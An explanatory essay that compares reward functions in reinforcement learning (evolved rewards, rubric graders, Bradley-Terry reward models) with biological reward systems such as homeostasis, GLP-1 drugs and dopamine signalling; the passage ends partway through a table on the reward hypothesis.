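In their first experiment, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat the food during that step before it escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step, which refills it. Each meal stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness, which depends on nothing else.

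The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In what they call the constant condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. The best reward function beat the best one that rewarded only eating:

| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward for eating alone |
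|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The reward for a half-open box helps the agent discover food. The agent has six possible actions: four movements, opening and eating. If it stands at a closed box and acts at random, it has a 1 in 6 chance of opening the box, but only a 1 in 36 chance of opening it and then eating on the next step. A reward for opening therefore arrives six times as often as a reward for eating.

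The agent also earns more reward by using both boxes. If it opens and eats from one box while the other is still open, it collects 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. If it waits at a single box, the other is usually closed, and the same two actions earn 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate more often in most environments. Agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait near one box for it to close.

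Even the small penalties for hunger matter. Reward functions that gave exactly 0 for hunger and a positive reward for eating did much worse. This task never ends, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. But the agent starts by estimating the value of every action as close to zero, and a penalty lowers the estimates for actions it has tried. Untried actions then look better, so the agent tries them.

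In a second condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function again gave a half-open box a higher reward than the usual state of hunger, though both rewards were negative (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

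The researchers made this result more likely in two ways. They set the boxes' chance of closing so that moving between them would be useful, and they let the reward depend on whether a box was open. The experiment shows that a reward for play can do best under such conditions, but not that animals have one. The evidence for that comes from elsewhere. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. A learned reward also fades if the thing it predicts stops following it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding.

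*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the Hungry Thirsty task that Booth and colleagues later used, and tested 3,240 reward functions on it. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although water adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best reward based only on eating penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. If avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agents drank and didn't eat enough, much like the agents in Booth's study.

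These searches tried every candidate on a list, which soon becomes impractical as the list grows. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead evolved small reward programs over many generations and found better ones for the same task. Adding two or four irrelevant random variables slowed the search only a little.

### Why rewarding success can fail completely

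The second experiment in the main paper gave the agent a different handicap. The agent, drawn as a bird, looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is only one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant. The model therefore can't represent that the next worm is somewhere else because the bird has just eaten in this spot. Since the new worm is never where the last one was, a bird rewarded only for eating goes back to the wrong place.

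The researchers added a possible reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. The best combination was:

r = 0.147 × (just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps gives a reward of about 0.49, and repeating it after twenty gives about 0.94. This difference keeps the bird moving through all the corridors. Over a life of 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate an average of 409 worms, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random and 1 for birds rewarded only for eating.

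A shaping reward of the kind Ng and colleagues described couldn't have helped the last group, because such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and under this bird's faulty model the best policy is to get stuck.

Rewarding fitness directly fails here because the learner's life is short or it can't remember what it needs to know. With unlimited time and a good enough learning algorithm, an agent in an unchanging world could learn to maximise fitness from a reward for fitness alone. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly argue that wanting food and sex is useful to people because they don't fully understand how the world works. Someone who did would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible.

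Psychologists often separate extrinsic motivation, such as working for food, from intrinsic motivation, such as playing for its own sake. In this framework, the two differ only in degree. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

All of these searches used a fitness score written by the researchers. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the score and simulated a population. Their agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but nothing its parent learned:

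reward = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (force of movement)

Both weights started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive for almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4 out of a maximum of 10. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for movement helps newborn agents, which have to find food by chance before they can learn to look for it. The same reward could be a disadvantage for adults that already know how to find food.

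When the researchers made food plentiful, the weights hardly evolved. Almost any agent could find enough to eat, so a better reward function brought little advantage.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators and let the rewards depend on an agent's sensed distance to the nearest predator or prey. An animal can't learn from being eaten, so an inherited fear seems useful. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for being near predators. In the other two, they evolved a positive one, along with a strong positive reward for being near other prey. In one run, the prey split into two lineages that both survived to the end. One stayed in larger groups, while the other turned away from predators more sharply.

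Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths. They did not evolve fear of pitfalls, even though falling into one lost them as much energy as ten pieces of food provided. Unlike predators, the pitfalls stayed still and did not kill outright, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

An outer search can respond only to what happens while it runs. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for useful drives to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and open doors or boxes. On a new puzzle, agents with the selected reward function averaged a success rate of 46 per cent over all of training, compared with less than 1 per cent for agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle.

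Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the original puzzles, with an extra action that instantly satisfied every drive. Their average success rate was 14 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without the extra action and 29 per cent for agents with no drives. The search had never included such an action, so it could not have rejected reward functions that made the action attractive. Natural selection has the same limitation with purified drugs, which did not exist for most of human evolution.

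Developers can also choose a quite different test of survival. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), language models write and mutate a population of reward programs, and a separate policy trains on each. A reward program survives if its own policy scores higher on it than random behaviour and at least as high as every other policy in the population. The aim is a varied collection of reusable behaviours, so nothing in the simulation has to find food or reproduce.

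### What a genome can reward

If gene survival is what matters in evolution, rewarding it directly might seem simplest. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes this for simulated agents. In one version, for each related genotype still alive, an agent receives a reward equal to the similarity between that genotype and its own. If the two genotypes match in eight places out of ten, the reward is 0.8.

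A simulation can calculate this because every agent's genes are in the computer's memory, but an animal has no organ that can detect its cousins' genes or track how many of its descendants are alive. A grandchild's birth also comes decades too late for anyone to learn from it which of their actions led to it.

Genes encode proteins that influence which receptors and nerve cells the body grows and how they connect. Genes can therefore link a sugar receptor on the tongue to a circuit that produces reward, but they can't link the number of descendants to that circuit because nothing in the body detects that number. Singh and colleagues' framework includes the same limit, since its outer search may consider only reward functions that the agent's internal architecture can represent.

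Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that people may have around 100 primary rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes. His examples include the taste of food when hungry, a pleasant touch and pain. The number is a rough guess and depends on how finely we divide rewards and punishers. Everything else, including money, becomes rewarding only through learning.

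Some of the built-in detectors monitor variables inside the body, such as blood sugar, which the body keeps near a setpoint. This makes reward depend on the body's needs. But as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, theories that derive reward from these needs still rely on evolution to explain the setpoints.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

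A living person can't rewrite these circuits, but medicine can change what they do. The most widely used example is a group of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that some neurons in the brainstem also make. Semaglutide and liraglutide activate GLP-1 receptors, and tirzepatide activates both these and the receptors for a second gut hormone. Patients eat less and lose weight, and some say food has become less tempting.

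Several different changes could explain this. *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* (Du, Yang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes between sensing a taste, liking the food, and wanting it. Kanagawa and Doya compare liking to an agent's reward function, and they compare wanting to its learned policy. By that comparison, a drug that reduced only wanting would not change the reward for eating.

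Du and colleagues find no consistent evidence that the drugs damage the sense of taste. There is better evidence, especially from animals, that the drugs reduce wanting. When researchers activated GLP-1 receptors in one part of the brainstem, animals worked less for sugar and no longer preferred a place where they had received tasty food. The animals showed no sign of nausea and moved around as much as before.

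*Quieting "Food Noise"* describes an experiment by van Bloemendaal and colleagues that tried to separate wanting from liking in people. Participants lay in a brain scanner while a light signalled that chocolate milk was coming. On a placebo, the reward areas of participants with obesity responded strongly to the light and weakly to the milk. Exenatide, another GLP-1 drug, reduced the response to the light and increased the response to the milk. Blocking GLP-1 receptors removed both effects. The review *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* similarly concludes that GLP-1 drugs reduce cravings and food intake without greatly reducing how much people like food.

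Du and colleagues are more cautious, because some patients do report less pleasure from eating, and neither brain scans nor questionnaires about craving measure wanting alone. Nausea, a common side effect, also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it can put a person off food at the time and teach them to avoid whatever they ate beforehand. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss* traces the nausea to GLP-1's action in the area postrema, a region of the brainstem, and notes that GLP-1 alone can make rodents avoid a flavour.

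The drugs may not target rich foods specifically either. In a randomised six-week trial, *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, participants on tirzepatide came to eat 72 per cent fewer calories at lunch than at the start. Their brains responded less to pictures of foods high in fat and sugar, but they cut down on fat, carbohydrate and protein by similar amounts, which suggests a general loss of appetite. Short-term studies of semaglutide, by contrast, have found a reduced preference for fatty foods.

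Some effects of semaglutide and liraglutide fade over time. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* cites a two-year trial of semaglutide in which better control of cravings lasted, and another study in which the drug suppressed appetite at 20 weeks but not significantly at 40 or 60. A study of liraglutide listed in *Examining the Omission of Dietary Quality Data* found weaker brain responses to food pictures after ten days, but the difference was gone by 12 weeks.

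In reinforcement learning terms, a GLP-1 drug seems to work partly by changing an input to the reward function. The hormone GLP-1 normally signals that a meal has arrived, and the drug produces much the same signal without the meal. Metoyer's extra action also changed the input, by setting the agent's recorded needs to zero. Unlike that action, the drugs may also affect motivation directly, because the brain's reward regions have GLP-1 receptors.

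### Brain stimulation and inherited differences

Deep brain stimulation acts on the brain more directly. Surgeons implant electrodes, thin wires that deliver small electrical pulses to a chosen region. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and occasionally for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. They can adjust the pulses or switch them off without another operation.

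Deep brain stimulation may target an area only a few millimetres across, but the current affects cells and passing nerve fibres with many different functions. Stimulation can change a patient's mood or make them more impulsive, and the surgery can cause bleeding or infection. Doctors can sometimes use it to relieve a symptom, but they can't use it to make a patient enjoy a particular activity, such as algebra.

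People also differ in their rewards before anyone intervenes. For example, a gene variant common in East Asia slows the breakdown of a toxic product of alcohol. Carriers flush and feel sick when they drink, and on average they drink less. Doctors prescribe the drug disulfiram to produce a similar reaction. Most inherited differences in personality, by contrast, involve many genes with small effects. Twin studies attribute roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in personality between people to genetic differences, but this figure applies to a population and doesn't measure how much of one person's character is inherited.

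Differences in behaviour can come from experience as well as from differences in reward. Govoni and colleagues describe the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience makes an individual avoid something and so never discover that it is usually harmless. For example, two people with identical reward circuits could end up with opposite tastes for oysters if only one of them had a bad oyster the first time.

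### How these changes compare with editing code

| | Precision | Reversibility | Side effects | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing reward code | Exact for the rule, but not for the behaviour it produces | Complete, if the developer kept the old code and policy | Unwanted behaviour after retraining | Developers decide |
| GLP-1 drugs | Receptors throughout the gut and brain | Appetite usually returns after the patient stops | Nausea and other digestive problems | The patient decides, with a doctor |
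| Deep brain stimulation | A small region with mixed functions | Doctors can stop the pulses, but can't undo surgical damage | Bleeding, infection, changes in mood | The patient decides, sometimes while severely ill |
| Inherited differences | Many genes, mostly with small effects | The genes last for life, though their effects can change | One gene can affect several traits | None |

An engineer can double the reward for one event without changing any others. No medical treatment can change human rewards nearly as precisely. Treatments also affect people differently. Du and colleagues describe patients who respond very little to GLP-1 drugs or whose appetite persists, whereas two copies of a program have the same reward function.

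A new reward function changes an artificial agent only through further training, whereas a drug or an electrode can change a person's motivation immediately, and learning then adds further changes. Patients who stop treatment keep the habits and memories they formed during it. A developer can discard everything an agent learned under the new reward by loading an earlier copy.

Patients also take part in the decision, unlike present-day agents. People usually ask for a drug to weaken their appetite because they want something else more, such as better health. They are using one motive to weaken another, and they can stop taking the drug if they dislike the result. When developers edit an agent's reward function, the reason for the change comes from them rather than from the agent.

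## How far the reward can be read: code, learned models and body signals

An engineer can find and double a reward in Hungry Thirsty within seconds, because the whole reward function is four numbers. The developers of a language model may have no such number to change, and a doctor who prescribes a drug to reduce appetite has none.

### Rewards written in code

Game scores and automatic tests are the easiest rewards to read. Suppose a language model has to write a function that sorts a list. A Python test program runs the function on a few lists, compares each result with the correct order, and returns 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Anyone who reads Python can work out what reward a given function would get. They can also see what the tests leave out. If none of the lists is empty, for instance, a function that crashes on an empty list still gets the full reward.

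Reading a verifiable reward like this one is easier than predicting how an agent will respond to it. The participants in Booth's study chose all four numbers themselves, but many didn't notice that the best policy under those numbers was to keep drinking.

### Rewards written in words

Hand-written code cannot check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. To score qualities like this, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, often with points for each. A rubric for answers about a child's fever might give 3 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for stating the maximum dose of the medicine, and 2 for using plain language. A grader, often a language model, reads each answer and awards the points.

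Two competent graders will probably agree about the dose but may disagree about whether "antipyretic" counts as plain language, in which case one gives the answer 8 points and the other gives it 6. The developer can read the plain-language criterion but has to test the grader to learn how strictly it applies that criterion. Replacing the grader with a newer model changes the reward function, even if the rubric stays the same.

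When a grader using a rubric picks the wrong answer, the rubric may or may not be at fault. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts such failures by what was wrong with the rubric and puts those with other causes in a separate category.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

People often recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one. Developers can therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score.

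The usual training method assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, 2 about 88 and 3 about 95.

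Training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 73 per cent. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the training algorithm makes a larger correction, raising B's score relative to A's.

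A single score from this process, such as 2.5, means nothing by itself, because adding 100 to both scores would leave the difference between them unchanged. The difference measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If 99 per cent of people prefer the version of a letter without a spelling mistake, the scores should differ by about 4.6. If people split 60 to 40 over which of two medical treatments an answer should recommend, the scores should differ by only about 0.4, although far more may depend on the treatment. If half the people strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the difference is 0, as it would be if nobody had a preference.

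A developer can calculate a reward model's score for any answer to several decimal places and get the same result each time. But the developer can't read the rule behind the score directly, because it is spread over the network's weights, often billions of them. To find out whether the model favours polite openings, the developer has to add one to many answers and compare the scores with and without it.

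Benchmarks test reward models on answers whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares earlier benchmarks and shows that nearly all of them reused existing prompts and that most had the reward model choose between only two answers. The new benchmark uses unseen prompts from people. Most of its 1,865 cases contain one good answer and three bad ones. The cases cover factual accuracy, focus, mathematics, precise instructions and safety, and a further group deals with ties. On average, reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

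That drop could occur even if the new prompts are not much harder, because the reward model now has to rank the good answer above three bad ones instead of one. Suppose it ranks a good answer above a bad one 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it ranks the good answer above all three bad ones only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the time. Choosing among four answers is still the more realistic test, because reinforcement learning has a language model try many answers and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Each extra answer is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one.

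### Reward as relief from a need

A reward model at least outputs an exact number for the reward. For a brain, researchers have neither that number nor the rule that produces it, so they have to propose a rule, work out what behavior it predicts, and check that against how animals behave.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed one for needs such as food, water and warmth. Drive measures how far variables like blood sugar and temperature are from their setpoints, and reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings:

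reward = drive before − drive after

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that the designer of a standard reinforcement learning model decides in advance what counts as reward. In a homeostatic model, what counts as reward depends on the body's needs.

In a simplified example, the body has a single energy level, h, with a setpoint of 100. Drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, (100 − h)², and a meal raises the level by 10.

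| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one. If the setpoint is 100 and the meal adds 10, an animal at 95 ends up at 105, which brings no benefit because it is still 5 away from the setpoint.

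The full theory covers several variables at once. For each variable it raises the distance from the setpoint to the power n, then adds the results together and takes the m-th root of the total:

drive = (|distance 1|ⁿ + |distance 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2 give the squared drive in the table. With two variables and the same exponents, a severe need reduces the reward for meeting the other one. If the animal at energy level 70 is also 40 units short of water, the meal's reward falls from 500 to about 187.

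The theory also predicts caution about risk. An animal at level 70 gets a reward of 800 from a guaranteed gain of 20. If it instead has an equal chance of gaining 10 or 30, the average gain is the same, but the average reward falls to (500 + 900) / 2 = 700.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints over time, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting the rewards and collecting the terms shows why. If D(t) is the drive at step t:

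return = D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γ D(2) + γ² D(3) + …]

The animal can't change its starting drive, D(0), so it can increase its return only by reducing the discounted sum of its later drives, the part in square brackets. An animal at its setpoint could starve itself until its drive is 100 and then eat its way back. If γ is 0.9, it loses 100 and later gains 100, but the gain counts as only 90. If γ were 1, the loss and the gain would cancel out, and the animal would have no reason to avoid starving itself.

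Salt is a good test of the theory. Rats normally avoid very salty water but drink it eagerly when they are short of sodium, and their dopamine neurons' response to its taste changes in the same way. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) built simulated rats with a setpoint for sodium. They adjusted the model until the simulated rats showed the real rats' low preference for potassium salt over sodium salt. The simulated rats' prediction errors then followed the pattern of the real dopamine responses.

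This is weaker support than it may appear, because the researchers could adjust the setpoint, the learning rate and several other numbers. Nobody has measured a sodium setpoint directly. According to a rival view, a stable level may only be the point where opposing processes balance, with nothing in the body representing a target. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. If so, the setpoint in the formula may be a useful summary rather than something scientists could locate in the brain.

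### Taste as an estimate

Sodium-deprived rats treat lithium salt much like sodium salt, although lithium does not restore their sodium. The nerve fibres that respond to the taste of sodium also respond to lithium. A chemical that blocks sodium channels on the tongue removes the dopamine response to salt in these rats. These findings suggest that the immediate reward depends on what the mouth detects rather than on what the body absorbs.

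Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses a mouthful's taste, smell and texture to estimate how much it will reduce the animal's drive, since the animal can't wait for digestion to find out. They use this idea to explain why animals like saccharin, which contains no energy, and why food that goes straight into a vein isn't rewarding.

They also simulate an older experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters disconnected that key and added a yellow one. In one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals soon switched to it. In the other, it sent the same amount of water directly into the stomach through a tube, and the animals showed no interest in the key. Yet water in the stomach did quench their thirst, because when animals received part of their water by each route, the total amount determined when they stopped.

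Duriez and colleagues add a rule for correcting the estimate. If K is the real effect of a mouthful on the body and K̂ is the effect that its taste suggests:

new K̂ = old K̂ + α (K − old K̂)

If a drink tastes as though it will supply 10 units of sodium but supplies only 4, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 9.4 after one drink, and repeated drinks bring it close to 4. On this account, taste plays a similar role to a reward model, since both quickly estimate something that would take too long to measure each time.

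### Signals from the gut and the blood

To improve the estimate, the brain has to find out what the food or drink really did. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) looked for that information in the dopamine neurons of mice. They withheld water overnight, let the mice drink for five minutes, and recorded individual neurons through a tiny lens in the brain.

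22 per cent of the neurons became active while the mice licked. A second wave of activity involved 39 per cent of the neurons. It came about ten minutes after the mice began drinking, roughly when water reaches the blood, and the bottle was already gone by then. Salty water that dehydrates the body produced the first wave but not the second. Water pumped into the stomach produced a delayed wave without any drinking.

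To find out whether the late signal matters for learning, the researchers gave mice two flavoured drinks. A pump put water into the mouse's stomach with every lick of one flavour and salt solution with every lick of the other. The mice learned to prefer the flavour paired with water. The researchers then repeated the training with only ten minutes of drinking per session and used light to silence the dopamine neurons for the following 50 minutes. These mice did not learn the preference. Since the neurons worked normally while the mice were drinking, the experiment is strong evidence that the late signal teaches mice which drinks will hydrate them.

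Such signals can travel through the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the gut and other organs. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) cut this nerve below the diaphragm in some mice and performed a sham operation on others. They then pumped a mixture of fat and sugar into the animals' stomachs. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose at once in the mice with an intact nerve but did not change in those with a cut nerve. Plain water had no effect in either group, so stretching of the stomach doesn't explain the result.

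Mice with the cut nerve were also less willing to work for food. When food took one lever press, they pressed about as often as the other mice. When it took five, they earned less food, and they also pressed less when the number of presses required kept rising. But when offered several foods for free, they chose the same ones as the other mice and ate similar amounts, so their enjoyment of food seemed intact.

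The vagus nerve may partly control how responsive the dopamine system is to rewards in general, not just to food. The other mice came to prefer places where they had received cocaine or used a running wheel, but the mice with the cut nerve did not. Their dopamine neurons also fired less often, even without food or drugs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the operation also cut fibres that carry signals from the brain to the gut, and the mice lived with the damage for some time before the tests.

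The heart may also contribute to reward. For example, a person's heart slows down before they place a bet. But Arinel and Abdelaal (2025) acknowledge in *The gut and heart’s role in reward processing* that researchers still need to move from correlations to evidence of cause.

### Where the primary reward for food arises

Findings like these led Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) to argue, in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, that the signal that sustains our interest in food arises during digestion, without our awareness. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. In their account, a delicious taste is a secondary reward whose value depends on the digestive signal, much as a banknote's value depends on what it can buy.

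*In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) describes human evidence for this view. In experiments that pair a flavour with calories, people learn to eat more of that flavour, and their brains respond to it more strongly. Neither effect depends on whether they come to like the flavour more. If digestive signals can change what people eat without changing what they report enjoying, asking them about pleasure will miss part of their reward.

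Sung and Small also use this view to challenge the common explanation that people overeat because food is very tasty. They suspect that a diet high in fat and sugar instead weakens the signals from the gut. In experiments, people ate more ultra-processed food than other food without rating it as more enjoyable. Keramati and Gutkin rely on tastiness to explain why animals keep eating when they are full, and add a bonus for very tasty food to their formula. With a bonus of 150, a meal at the setpoint gives a reward of 50 instead of −100.

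*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* defends the older view that the reward comes from taste and smell, and that the effects of digestion only change how rewarding a particular flavour is. It points out that animals don't learn to work for food that goes straight into the stomach unless the amounts are large. This is partly because food in the stomach takes effect too slowly to reward a particular action.

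The experiment with flavoured drinks fits either view. Grove and colleagues paired the water with a flavour because earlier attempts to train animals with water in the stomach alone had failed. Arinel and Abdelaal cite a result that is harder to explain under the older view, in which mice worked to receive stimulation of the vagus neurons that connect to the gut. These mice had nothing to taste, so a gut signal can apparently be rewarding by itself if it arrives fast enough.

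Part of the disagreement is about which stage should be called the "primary reward". Both sides accept that the mouth provides quick information and that slower signals from the body correct it. A developer who wanted to edit the reward for eating would have to know which of these to change, and neuroscientists don't yet agree.

### Dopamine neurons that carry different errors

Dopamine might seem the obvious place to read off a reward signal. But even if every dopamine neuron carried a perfect prediction error, the error alone wouldn't reveal the reward. Rearranging the formula for δ gives:

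r(t) = δ + V(t) − γ V(t+1)

A reward prediction error of 0 can mean that an animal expected nothing and got nothing, or that it fully expected juice and got it. To work out the reward, a researcher would also need to know what the animal expected.

Dopamine neurons don't all carry the same error. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound, then replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise. The dopamine response to the sound became smaller in the ventral striatum, where it reflects predicted reward, because the mice had not learned to expect anything from the noise. In the tail of the striatum, the response to the animal's movement became larger because the noise did not predict that movement. A scientist who recorded only the ventral striatum would get a very different idea of what the change meant to the mouse than one who recorded only the tail.

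Brain regions also respond differently to the same reward. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, mice received unexpected water drops of 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Larger drops triggered more dopamine release in all four regions measured, but dopamine release tracked drop size less closely in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala than in the striatum.

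One dopamine neuron may signal that a reward was better than expected while another signals that it was worse. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) describes work by Margarida Sousa and colleagues in which dopamine neurons together represent a range of possible rewards, with different sizes and arrival times. Suppose one neuron's prediction is 3 drops of juice and another's is 7. When 5 drops arrive, the first neuron signals an error of +2 and the second an error of −2. The average error is 0, which hides the range of outcomes the animal considered possible. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* also reports large differences between individual neurons, which their positions in the midbrain did not explain well.

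Separate neurons seem to deal with separate needs at some stages of a meal but not at others. Grove and colleagues pumped water or liquid food into the stomach and found no relation between the strength of a neuron's responses to the two. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, studied responses to tones that signalled to mice that food or water was available. Most of the neurons responded to both tones (72 per cent in hungry mice and 62 per cent in thirsty ones), but they responded more strongly to the tone for whatever the animal lacked.

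The researchers then created artificial hunger in well-fed mice by activating neurons in the hypothalamus that normally become active when an animal needs food. The response to the food tone grew larger than in mice that had gone without food, while the response to the water tone did not change. This is close to editing a single term in a reward function, but it required genetically modified neurons, brain surgery and a drug, and the researchers had to run the experiment to find out which responses would change.

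### Testing a reward that nobody wrote

Researchers study reward in the brain much as developers study a reward model, by changing one thing and measuring the effect, but the developers' experiments are far easier. A program can score thousands of versions of an answer in a few minutes without changing the reward model. A mouse has to go without water overnight before each test, and it learns from every drink, so it has changed slightly by the next test.

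Most of the experiments described here would be unacceptable in people. Researchers who study human reward have to combine evidence from choices, ratings, brain scans and the effects of drugs, none of which measures the reward signal directly. Much of the detail comes from experiments on rodents, which mostly concern food, water and drugs. Rodent experiments are less useful for studying rewards that come from thoughts about other people, such as the pleasure of a friend's approval. Any statement of a human reward function is therefore a hypothesis that a new experiment could overturn.

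The rewards in modern AI training are often only partly explicit too. A developer might train a language model with a sum such as this:

r = w₁ × (tests passed) + w₂ × (points from the rubric) + w₃ × (score from the reward model)

The developer can read this line and change any of the weights. But if a language model applies the rubric, only the first of the three terms comes from a rule that a person can read in full. Neural networks produce the other two, and the developer has to run experiments to find out what they reward.

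## One task or a whole life: what the reward covers

A chess program's reward covers only chess, whereas hunger can motivate a person to fish, plough a field, queue at a bakery or stay in a dull job. It can also motivate people to do jobs that did not exist when the circuits for hunger evolved.

Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that people can also store and exchange much of what rewards them. A meal provides energy for the next day's work, and wages can be saved and spent on something else. An agent that learns a video game from its score uses each point to update what it has learned, but can't save the point or exchange it for anything else.

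Artificial agents also tend to stop learning once they have mastered their task. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to researchers' practice of giving the agent a task with a best solution and ending training when the agent gets close to it. The paper urges researchers to also study agents that keep adapting.

These differences leave open whether a reward that covers a whole life must differ in kind from a reward for chess. Perhaps a designer could write one reward function that combines food, friendship and chess into a single number.

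### Five conditions for a single number

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true.

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an equal chance of either of two histories. They may belong to the agent or to a designer who wants the agent to pursue them. A reward function represents the goal if it ranks policies just as the preferences do. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward function that depends only on the latest step can do this if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions.

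| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view at all on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does when each is only the prize for heads, and tails brings chocolate either way | Choosing the apple when it is certain and the banana when it depends on the coin |
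| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any chance of the worst option, however small |
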